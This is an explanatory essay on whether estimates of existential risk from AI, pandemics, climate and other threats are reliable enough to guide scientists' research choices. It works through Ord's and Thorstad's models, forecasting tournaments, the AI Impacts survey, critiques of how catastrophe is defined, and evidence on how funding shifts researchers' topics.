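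Suppose the true figure is 0.4% instead of 10%. The ratio falls from 1,000 to 40, and A is still clearly the better choice. If A were a crowded field, though, the same error would reverse the ranking. An error this large is realistic, since Ord puts the existential risk from AI at 10% and the superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38%, though Ord counts more outcomes over a longer period.

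| Risk from A | Researchers on A | Value of one more researcher on A, compared with B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,000 times |
| 0.4% | 1,000 | 40 times |
| 10% | 50,000 | 20 times |
| 0.4% | 50,000 | 0.8 times |

Errors in the two estimates can also compound. If the estimate for A were 25 times too high and the estimate for B were 25 times too low, correcting both would shrink the ratio from 1,000 to 1.6.

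The two threats might also differ in how easy they are to reduce. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that this rarely makes more than a hundredfold difference. It assumes that doubling the resources spent on a typical problem gives a 10% chance of solving it. If a problem were ten times easier, one doubling would be certain to solve it, and few problems that easy remain unsolved. A problem ten times harder would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same 10% chance, and most solvable problems are easier than that. If A were a hundred times harder to reduce than B, the ratio of 1,000 would fall to 10, but the ratio of 40 would fall to 0.4.

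If that argument is right, researchers can make some choices almost entirely on the size of the risk. Ord's estimate for AI is a hundred million times his estimate for stellar explosions, and no plausible difference in difficulty could outweigh that. But his estimate for AI is only three times his estimate for engineered pandemics, so a biologist choosing between those two should pay far more attention to the other factors.

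The formula also fails, *Against neglectedness* argues, for problems where work does little good until it is finished. One reader of the article on tractability gave the example of a Covid vaccine. Nobody had spent anything on one when the disease appeared, but raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, because neither sum could get a vaccine to billions of people. Raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a real difference.

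Ord also has a rule for the world as a whole, which *A critique of The Precipice* quotes. When nobody knows which risks are easier to reduce, people should divide resources among them in proportion to what each adds to the total risk. This follows from the formula, because each person who moves to A makes the next one a little less useful there, and moving stops helping once risk divided by researchers is the same for both threats. With 11,000 researchers and the original estimates, the best split is about 10,890 on A and 110 on B. If the risk from A is really 0.4%, it is 8,800 and 2,200.

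The first few thousand researchers to move from B to A would be right to do so under either estimate. If everyone fully followed the 10% estimate, B would have a twentieth of the researchers it should. According to the critique, Ord hardly tries to estimate how easy each risk is to reduce, although he admits that it matters.

Marta can't use a ranking of threats to decide whether to leave influenza vaccine research, because the decision depends on the absolute size of the risk. If the 3% estimate for engineered pandemics is 25 times too high, the 240 lives she might save by moving fall to about 10. If her vaccine work would save 50, correcting the estimate would reverse her decision, even if engineered pandemics and asteroids stayed in the same order.

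### Why write the numbers down

Karger argues that people who debate these risks already rely on probabilities but seldom state them. People at a congressional hearing on AI assume that the risk is large enough to discuss, but hardly anyone there gives a starting estimate. With a reference set of probabilities, people can say how far their estimates are from the experts' and what they think the experts missed. Karger compares such a set to the surveys of professional forecasters that have tracked expected inflation and growth since the 1960s.

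Directing researchers by the size of a risk only works if everyone is estimating the same thing. Karger's team spent about six months on definitions, because earlier claims about AI risk covered everything from people being annoyed by AI to human extinction. In another of his projects, people who were worried about AI and people who were sceptical disagreed sharply about the risk by 2100. When both groups estimated the chance that within 1,000 years AI would cause extinction, or halve the population and leave people much worse off, the worried group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing, which they might never have discovered by arguing over whether AI was dangerous.

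Karger doesn't think anyone should base decisions on forecasts alone. He mentioned research by Michael Horowitz and others on why American intelligence agencies made so little use of accurate crowd forecasts. Part of the reason was that officials wanted explanations and weren't ready to act on a number alone. A scientist deciding how to spend the next ten years would probably want at least as much explanation, so a table of percentages may be easy to produce but not very useful without the reasoning behind it.

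Aird had a more practical reason for collecting estimates. He expected people to rely on Ord's figures for perhaps a dozen years, as they had on the 2008 survey, and hoped that seeing many estimates would keep readers from fixating on one. He also put a blank spreadsheet at the top of his post so that readers could write down their own figures before seeing anyone else's. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) keeps an expanded version of the database, partly to help researchers think about how they would make their own estimates.

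### Thorstad's objection

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that a higher risk often does not mean a higher priority if "value at stake" includes the long-term future, although the formula seems to imply that it always does. He begins with a simple model from Ord in which every century that humanity survives is worth v, every century carries the same risk of extinction, r, and nothing has any value after extinction.

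Humanity has a 1 − r chance of surviving this century, a (1 − r)² chance of surviving the next one as well, and so on. The expected value of the whole future is therefore:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century this is 4v, and at 0.1% it is 999v.

Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, which comes to v/r. The gain is:

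fr × v/r = fv

The value of cutting the risk by a given fraction doesn't depend on r, because r cancels out. If r is 20%, cutting it by a tenth adds two percentage points to the chance of surviving to a future worth 5v, a gain of 0.1v. If r is 2%, the same cut adds only 0.2 points, but the future is worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.1v. When the risk is higher, people have more of it to remove, but the future they could save is shorter. If they can instead remove a fixed number of percentage points, their work is less valuable when the risk is high. One point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%.

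(The title of Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023) could give the impression that hopeful people are better at preventing disasters. Thorstad's claim is that preventing a disaster is worth more if the world is otherwise safe.)

Thorstad also tried more generous assumptions. If each century is worth more than the last, reducing risk becomes more valuable, but a high r then lowers that value even more. Cutting the risk by a tenth in this and every future century is worth only five-ninths of v when r is 20%.

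Thorstad's result doesn't affect the choice between threats A and B, because anyone who prevents either one saves the same future, so the ratio of 1,000 still holds. The result also matters little to someone who cares only about people alive this century. Their gain is fr × v, which doubles when the risk doubles, and Thorstad accepts that some work may be worth doing for the sake of present people alone. He disputes the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more important than, for example, reducing poverty. If he is right, telling a malaria researcher that humanity has a one in six chance of catastrophe every century is a poor way to argue that future generations need her help.

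### Whether the danger will pass

Most people who think the risk is high don't expect it to stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought civilisations go through a "time of perils", when they have the power to destroy themselves and haven't yet learned to control it. If humanity survives this period, it may be safe for a very long time, so preventing a catastrophe now would save far more than if the risk stayed high.

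Thorstad calculates what this would mean. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and then drops permanently to a lower level, s. A safe future is worth v(1 − s)/s, and cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth:

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − s)/s

The first part is the gain during the dangerous centuries and can never exceed v. The second is the improved chance of reaching safety, and it can be enormous. With r at 20%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth:

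| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same odds every day for a year. The first should spend heavily on surviving until Monday. The second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time they have.

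Whether a higher estimate should attract more researchers also depends on how long the danger lasts. The value of cutting the risk by a given fraction depends on r(1 − r)^(N − 1), where r is the risk per century and N is the number of centuries the danger lasts. This term is largest when r is 1/N. If the danger lasts two centuries, raising r from 10% to 20% makes the same fractional cut about 78% more valuable. If it lasts ten centuries, the same rise makes the cut about 30% less valuable. A table of risks for this century alone doesn't show how long each danger lasts, so readers can't tell which case applies.

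Thorstad doubts that the period of high risk will be short and that almost no risk will remain afterwards. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but he finds little detail on how that would reduce the risk by so much. Many countries contain only about 5% of the world's people, so protecting humanity might become up to twenty times as important to them if all nations acted as one. Thorstad thinks that would help, but that the effect would have to be orders of magnitude larger for the argument to work. Leopold Aschenbrenner uses an economic model to argue that richer societies will spend more on safety and eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad replies that the model treats consumption as the source of the risk, whereas the threats people fear most come from new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, which they have little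 incentive to do when other countries share the benefit. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but natural risks are a tiny part of Ord's total, and an AI that had taken over the Earth would probably not spare a small colony on Mars.

Thorstad leaves out one important argument because he says it raises too many questions for one paper. Advanced AI might end the dangerous period, for example by helping a single body manage every other risk. But AI makes up more than half of Ord's estimate of total risk, and people who expect it to transform the world this century have more reason than most to think that the danger will end soon, whether through catastrophe or lasting safety.

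His doubts also don't show that a short time of perils is very unlikely, which the calculation requires. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability that humans will survive for a billion years. Suppose someone gives only a 5% chance to the most favourable case in the table, worth 160v, and otherwise expects a constant 20% risk. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 8v on average, or 80 times what it would be worth if the risk were certain to stay at 20%. Almost all of that value comes from the 5% chance, which is a guess about the distant future and even harder to check than estimates of this century's risk.

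## The case that the estimates are too unreliable to direct research

Every calculation that favours research on engineered pandemics over influenza, or on AI over asteroids, starts from someone's estimate of the risk. Some critics think nobody can estimate these risks well. Others think the people making the estimates are unrepresentative, or that the figures are too high, or that it isn't clear what they are estimates of. These objections would affect a researcher's choice in different ways, and one of them mainly makes small risks look larger.

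### No past cases and no theory

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that forecasters can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. They can count similar past events, derive the number from a theory both sides trust, or ask the sceptic to trust their judgement.

Car insurers can estimate risk well by counting past accidents among similar drivers. There is no single correct group of drivers to use, but choosing a different one might change the estimate by only 20% or so. The choice is harder in politics. No country had ever left the eurozone by 2015, so a forecaster estimating the chance of a Greek exit could look at how often negotiations fail, or at how often countries withdraw from international agreements. For AI, people have tried comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents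 that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Scientists can use theory to estimate the risk from large asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy increases, and extend that pattern to impacts large enough to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Forecasters have no similar pattern to extend for AI. Some estimate how much computation a human-level system would need by assuming that it would need about as much as a brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control the system.

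That leaves judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In Karger's tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters gave answers too close to zero to see on the graph. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, shows AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ranging from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. Taking the middle of such a range adds no evidence to the individual answers. Narayanan and Kapoor also read the reasons that the tournament's forecasters gave, and found the kind of speculation that anyone might offer. One was that AI might accidentally kill humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

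Narayanan and Kapoor apply their conclusion only to public policy. They think a government that restricts people's freedom must justify the restriction to them, and that a forecaster's hunch isn't an adequate justification. They don't object to academic forecasting, and they accept that forecasts may help private decision makers. Marta, the influenza virologist, is a private decision maker when she chooses her own experiments, whereas a public agency that moved half its influenza budget to engineered pandemics would have to explain itself to taxpayers and to the scientists who lost their grants. But if the 3% estimate is a guess, that is as much a problem for Marta as for the agency.

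Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that assigning probabilities to rare and unique events is useful in general and can be useful for policy. She disclosed that she worked for Metaculus, a forecasting platform. One reader of the original essay objected more specifically that uncertainty applies to both sides' claims. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and that is also a forecast about something unprecedented.

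The reader is right, and the point also applies to research. If nobody can tell whether a risk is 10% or 0.01%, nobody can know that it is small enough to ignore. The objection therefore gives Marta no reason to prefer influenza, though it is a good reason to distrust any ranking that would change if a 3% estimate turned out to be 1%.

### When the argument itself is wrong

Twelve years before *The Precipice*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied estimates that seem reassuringly low. They pointed out that when a scientific report calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the result holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound, the full probability is:

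P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the chance of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is what the report calculates. P(X|not A) is the chance if the argument is flawed.

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so we give it only a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. If it is flawed, we know much less, but a catastrophe still seems very unlikely, so we call that one in a thousand too:

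P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The risk is now just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so the total would barely change if the report had given a figure of one in a trillion. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) notes that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who had studied whether the Large Hadron Collider could create a dangerous black hole, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but nobody can be nearly that sure that a long argument contains no mistake.

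A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that biomedical journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of their papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many errors never lead to a retraction. Errors can be in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Lord Kelvin calculated the Earth's age as 20 to 40 million years before anyone knew about radioactive heating.

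The same thing happened in a safety assessment. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven, physicists estimated a risk below two in a billion per year that it would create a form of matter able to consume the planet. Their argument had about 30 steps. A one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance of at least one error, which is over a million times the estimated risk. There was in fact a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed after the machine had been running for five years. The physicists had taken the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for survivorship bias. (When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected this, their estimate was lower than the original, at under one in a trillion per year.)

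Independent arguments can reduce the problem. For the Large Hadron Collider, physicists first argued that any black holes it made would evaporate. If that was wrong, any that survived should be unable to lose their electric charge. If that was wrong too, cosmic rays would already have made similar black holes, which would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The planet is in danger only if all three arguments fail. Ord and colleagues commended this approach but wanted more work on how likely such a failure was. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and the safety case had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good argument for a figure that low.

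In relative terms, this correction changes low estimates much more than high ones. Ord's later table gives one in a billion for stellar explosions. If that figure made no allowance for a flawed argument, the calculation above would raise it to one in a million, and AI would be 100,000 times as likely as stellar explosions to cause a catastrophe, rather than 100 million times as likely. A scientist choosing which of the two to study would still choose AI. Ord and colleagues say the correction might only raise a 10% estimate to 10.001%.

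Speculative arguments are much more likely to be flawed than physics papers. Reasonable doubts about such an argument can easily halve a high estimate of risk, but making the estimate negligible takes near certainty that the argument fails. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is an even chance that Carlsmith's six-step argument about AI fails, and that the risk is only 0.1% if it does. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5% then becomes about 2.6%. To bring it down to 0.1%, the sceptic would have to be 98% sure that the argument fails, and also sure that there is no risk if it does.

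Narayanan and Kapoor object that no model can calculate the chance that it is itself wrong, so anyone who follows this advice ends up adding guesses to the model's result. That is true, but a rough guess about the chance of error is better than assuming, in effect, that the chance is zero. Ord and colleagues admit that their own argument might be mistaken, but reply that even if the chance of that were 90%, the report's estimate of one in a billion should still rise to about one in ten million.

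### Who answers, and what they are asked

The AI Impacts survey of 2023 was meant to replace one person's judgement with thousands. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers. Of these, 2,778 took part, a response rate of roughly 14%. The answers of the other 86% could have changed the results a great deal. Among those who answered one of the three direct questions about extinction, about 47% gave a chance of at least 10%. Among everyone invited, that share could be anywhere from 6%, if none of the others would have given such a chance, to 93%, if all of them would have.

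It isn't obvious in which direction the AI Impacts survey is biased. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that junior researchers and people eager to be heard were more likely to reply. She also criticised AI Impacts for leaving out two conferences on the ethics of AI, whose participants may see these risks differently.

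Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey after reading its questions. He thought many of them reflected the perspective of people who already fear an AI catastrophe, and he objected to being asked to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. He also doubted that most participants analyzed the risk carefully, and the survey did not ask them to support their answers. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, because the survey asked about human extinction without specifying how AI would cause it.

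The wording of the survey's questions affected the answers. The median was 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI, but 10% in the randomly chosen group whose question specified human inability to control AI as the reason. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, because failing to control AI is only one way for AI to cause the outcome. Perhaps mentioning a cause made the disaster easier to imagine. If so, the more specific question van Erven requests might raise the estimates.

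Some critics also distrusted the survey because AI Impacts had received money from organisations linked to effective altruism, which have supported campaigns about existential risk from AI. Katja Grace, the lead researcher, replied that AI Impacts' staff disagree with one another more than people think, and that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments. She also said there should be at least one survey on whether AI researchers consider extinction a real concern. Her team had tried to address earlier complaints by inviting more people from more conferences.

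A simple count is probably a better defence. More than 1,200 researchers who had published at leading AI venues gave a chance of at least 10%, and that remains true whatever everyone else thinks. The count shows that many well-informed people take the risk seriously, which might be enough to make Marta read their arguments, but it doesn't show that 5% is the right number to use in calculating how much good she could do.

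Even a perfect response rate would leave some bias. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Something similar must be true in most fields, including Marta's, since few people would spend a career on influenza if they thought it was unimportant. Whatever the superforecasters' leanings, their median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was only 0.38%.

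### The forecasters' record

*Critical Review of The Precipice* argues that predictions of the end of the world have a long history and a poor record, so new ones deserve some scepticism. They do, but the record is weaker evidence against them than it seems. People can look back on such predictions only if the world did not end, so they would find only failures however great the danger had been. And someone who gave a 10% chance of disaster was not wrong merely because the disaster didn't happen.

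Forecasts of things that can go either way are more useful to check. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) examines 38 questions from Karger's tournament whose answers were known by mid-2025. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that participants assigned in 2022 to four results that AI systems later achieved.

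| What AI systems achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But the same improvement in language models led to all four results, so anyone who expected that improvement to be slow was bound to be wrong about all of them. The errors therefore shouldn't be counted as four separate failures.

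The forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't do better than extending the trend.

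Accuracy on these questions was unrelated to beliefs about long-run risk, with correlations all close to zero. Marta would therefore learn almost nothing about whether to trust the experts' 3% for extinction from AI or the superforecasters' 0.38% by checking who had been right so far. Faster progress in AI doesn't show that the higher figure is correct either. It may leave people less time to make AI safe, but the risk also depends on whether powerful AI would turn against people, which can't be judged from an exam score. The institute expects to learn more when another group of questions resolves in 2030.

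Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that even a long record would show whether a forecaster is reliable on very small probabilities. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. The first always reports it, while the second reports 1% whenever it is lower than that. Under a common scoring rule, each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of the better score. A forecaster who routinely reported one-in-a-million risks as 1% could therefore have an excellent record.

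The enormous number depends on how the comparison is set up. The two forecasters answer different questions, and most of the events are not especially rare, so luck hides the difference between them. The difference would show up much faster in a test of rare events. If somebody gave each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance and the forecasts were right, there would be only about a 5% chance that none of the events happened (0.99^300). Researchers could run such a test, though they would then have to assume that people who exaggerate the chance of a rare political or medical event also exaggerate the chance of extinction, which seems plausible but would be hard to confirm.

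### Estimates that look too high

Thorstad, whose argument about constant risk would make existential risk a lower priority, also thinks many published estimates are too high. In his essay series *Exaggerating the risks*, he examines climate change, AI and biological threats.

For biological threats, he started with a dozen reasons to doubt that the risk of an existential catastrophe is high in the near future, then asked whether anyone had published an argument strong enough to overcome them. He looked at estimates by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie and found that many were orders of magnitude lower than those of leading effective altruists. He also thought the two had given little credible support for even these lower figures.

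Ord estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe from climate change at 1 in 1,000. *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* quotes Halstead's best guess for the indirect risk as about 1 in 100,000. Halstead had written hundreds of pages on how warming might cause a catastrophe and struggled to get the risk above 1 in 1,000, so Ord's estimate is at the top of the range Halstead found plausible. This is a fairly clear case of a well-known estimate looking too high after someone studied the subject in detail.

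The evidence is too mixed to conclude that estimates generally shrink under scrutiny. Millett and Snyder-Beattie published their figures in 2017, three years before Ord's book, so the lower estimates came first. Carlsmith raised his estimate for AI from 5% to more than 10%. Critics need to make their case separately for each threat.

The effect on research priorities also depends on which estimates are wrong. If only Ord's climate figure is a hundred times too high, AI is 10,000 times as likely as climate change to cause an existential catastrophe, instead of 100 times. If all his figures are too high by the same factor, the order of the threats stays the same.

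### What counts as a catastrophe

Even an accurate probability of existential catastrophe is of little use if people don't know what counts as one. Seth Baum made this point in a reply to Beard and colleagues, which he summarised in the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020). Every definition sets a minimum severity, and the probability depends on that minimum.

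Suppose, to use invented figures, that there is a 20% chance of a nuclear war by 2100. Three in ten such wars would kill a tenth of humanity, and one in a hundred would kill everyone. The risk from nuclear war is then 20% if we mean any war, 6% if we mean a global catastrophe, and 0.2% if we mean extinction. Somebody who compared the 6% with an estimate of extinction from AI would overstate the risk of extinction from nuclear war thirtyfold.

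Beard and colleagues had set the minimum at the collapse of civilisation, but they were judging methods rather than comparing threats. That is a reasonable defence of their ratings, but Baum's point still applies to anyone who ranks threats by comparing the resulting numbers.

Baum also questioned whether people always need an estimate. If an action would reduce a risk and has no downside, people should take it whatever the size of the risk. This is sensible advice about easy precautions such as hand-washing, but it rarely applies to the choice of a research topic, because a scientist who takes up one problem has to give up another. Marta would need an estimate to decide whether to abandon four years of influenza research.

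The estimate also depends on how the forecaster assumes people will respond to the risk. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if we were certain to deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of an impact would be close to zero, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody needs to work on deflection. We can estimate what the asteroid risk would be if nobody worked on it, but this is much harder for AI because the companies that make it more powerful also try to make it controllable, since customers want products that follow instructions.

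Cremer and Kemp, who both worked at institutes that study existential risk (Cremer at Oxford, Kemp at Cambridge), argue in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that definitions of existential risk also contain moral judgements many readers would reject. Their main example is Nick Bostrom's definition, under which humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it permanently fails to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest control over nature that is possible. Taken literally, this definition would count a billion years in which people lived sustainably and fairly, but without major new technology, as a catastrophe, along with extinction in a nuclear war.

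Ord's definition, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, sounds more neutral. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then take its time working out what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can identify the threats to our potential without some idea of what it is. It can also be hard to tell what an estimate covers. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* expresses uncertainty about whether Ord's one in ten estimate for unaligned AI included the deliberate misuse of AI, or a gradual loss of human values as AI systems took over more decisions.

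Suppose two researchers agree that there is a 1% chance of extinction this century and a separate 2% chance that humanity permanently loses its industry and farming. The researcher who regards both as existential catastrophes puts existential risk at 3%, and the one who would be content with a world of hunter-gatherers puts it at 1%. In a survey, they would appear to disagree about the facts, when they differ only in what they count as an existential catastrophe.

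Cremer and Kemp are also worried about who makes these judgements. Most of the field is in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its money comes from a few technology billionaires. They think its most influential work relies on a form of utilitarianism in which creating more happy people makes the world better. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. Values can also affect what people do with an estimate. Ord considers AI the largest risk and accepts that slowing its development could help, but he recommends research on making it safe. Someone less enthusiastic about advanced technology could accept his one-in-ten estimate and conclude that people should stop building AI.

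The best answer to much of this is to ask specifically about extinction. Cremer and Kemp concede that most people would agree extinction should be avoided, whether they care about the suffering of those who die or about the generations who would never exist. They recommend separating the study of how likely extinction is from the study of which futures are best. Karger's tournament already has a separate extinction question, so most of their criticism doesn't apply to its figures, though it does apply to Ord's table. The objection about the field's concentration is harder to answer. The field's defenders can fairly say that people with other values dominate almost every other area of research. That may justify having such a field, but it doesn't make the field's estimates independent of one another.

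### Choosing without numbers

Most of these critics don't offer researchers a better way to compare threats, and researchers still have to work on something. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people who manage risks often have only imprecise and disputed probabilities, drawn from experts' qualitative judgement, and must use them because doing nothing is also a choice. It compares AI to the space shuttle *Challenger*, where the engineers who warned NASA about the launch had no large statistical trials to rely on.

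Marta is in that position. If her influenza work would save 50 lives, and moving would save 240 at a 3% risk from engineered pandemics, the two choices would save the same number of lives at a risk of about 0.6%. If saving lives is all she cares about, staying with influenza makes sense only if she thinks the risk is lower. If she refuses to estimate the risk, she still has to choose, and neither she nor anyone else can see what her choice assumes.

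A commenter on AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter suggested starting with thresholds of this kind, because people care about such probabilities only as they relate to specific decisions. This would make Marta's task easier, since she would only have to know whether the risk was above 0.6%, not whether it was 3% or 6%. But it wouldn't settle the matter if credible estimates fell on both sides of the threshold, which could easily happen when they differ by a factor of a hundred.

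Marta might also look for work that is worthwhile at either end of the range. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should do the same by adopting policies that help even if the risk from AI is negligible. Marta could work on a faster way to make vaccines, which would be useful against both seasonal influenza and an engineered virus. Not every scientist has an option like that. An astronomer wondering whether to retrain in AI safety would still have to compare the two fields.

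This general reply works well against the complaint that estimates are subjective and that nobody has a track record of predicting extinction, because an unstated ranking is just as subjective and has no better record. The reply also fits the formula for flawed arguments, which adjusts an estimate rather than discarding it.

The reply is less convincing against the charge that the estimates are biased. If most published figures err in the same direction, scientists who follow them could do worse than those who ignore them, and writing the figures down would only spread the error. A stated number also doesn't always make a ranking clearer. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the chance of an AI disaster at only 15%, which bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their figure was about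 a thousand times lower. The reply meets the objections of Baum and of Cremer and Kemp only when an estimate names the outcome it covers, because a reader given a probability of "catastrophe" has to guess which futures the forecaster wanted to avoid.

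## The case that skills, careers and funding decide what researchers study

Suppose Marta decides that the risk from engineered pandemics is well above 0.6%, the level at which moving would save as many lives as staying. By her own arithmetic she should leave influenza, but she may stay because her skills, equipment and reputation are all in that field. If she moves, she will spend a few years learning, and the committees that award jobs and grants will compare her first papers with the work of specialists. Marta would bear most of the burden of moving, while everyone alive would benefit from a slightly safer world. People who hold this view would expect a survey to find virologists who believe the 3% estimate but haven't changed what their laboratories do.

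RPI's *Analysis shows that scientists change their research interest in patterns* (2017) describes a study which found that few researchers leave their first focus, and that those who do move gradually and tend to take favourite topics with them. This doesn't prove that moving is hard, because someone who loves influenza viruses would stay even if moving were easy. To measure how hard it is, researchers need to see what scientists will give up in order to stay.

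### How much money it takes

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses targeted grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to estimate how much extra money makes up for a topic being further from a scientist's existing work. Scientists usually propose their own projects to the NIH, but the agency also sets money aside for topics it has chosen, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. Each call in the study offered roughly $2 million to $3 million. Some calls offered more than others, and some scientists already worked close to a call's topic while others would have had to change a lot. Myers compared how strongly money and closeness to the topic affected scientists' decisions to apply.

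He measured closeness with a formula designed to find related articles in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The formula gives each topic in a document a weight of λ/√f, where λ depends on how often the document mentions the topic and f is how common the topic is across all documents. To compare two documents, it multiplies their weights for each topic they share and adds up the results.

Suppose Marta compares a call on engineered viruses with one of her papers. Both mention vaccines, a topic in 1% of documents, and haemagglutinin (a protein on the surface of influenza viruses), a topic in 0.01% (both frequencies are invented). If λ is 1 throughout, vaccines add 1/0.01 = 100 to the score and haemagglutinin adds 1/0.0001 = 10,000, so sharing a rare topic counts for far more than sharing a common one. Marta would then score her other papers against the call. Myers tried several ways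 of combining such scores, including taking the highest or the median.

His data contained about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call, and the scientist applied in about 1 in 1,800 of them. In one version of the analysis, being one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) closer to the topic raised the chance of applying by about 16 in 10,000, while increasing the money by one standard deviation raised it by only about 2 in 10,000. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) adds that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

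Getting researchers to move one standard deviation further from their earlier work took about four times the expected funding. The online appendix to Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* shows how small that move is. A virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys might next test a dengue vaccine in rhesus monkeys, or a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. The DNA vaccine project is about one standard deviation further from the Zika work than the dengue project is, but most people outside virology would have trouble seeing it as a change of subject.

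The dollar figures differ between versions of the research. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an early draft, which put the price of one standard deviation at an extra $1 million a year. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, estimated instead that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change direction by 30%, more than the NIH awards under any of its common grants. (The money pays for research, so a funder that spends it gets more than a change of topic.)

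Myers also found that targeted funding changed what the winning scientists studied, though apparently not permanently. He compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the call's aims, but both effects faded after four to five years.

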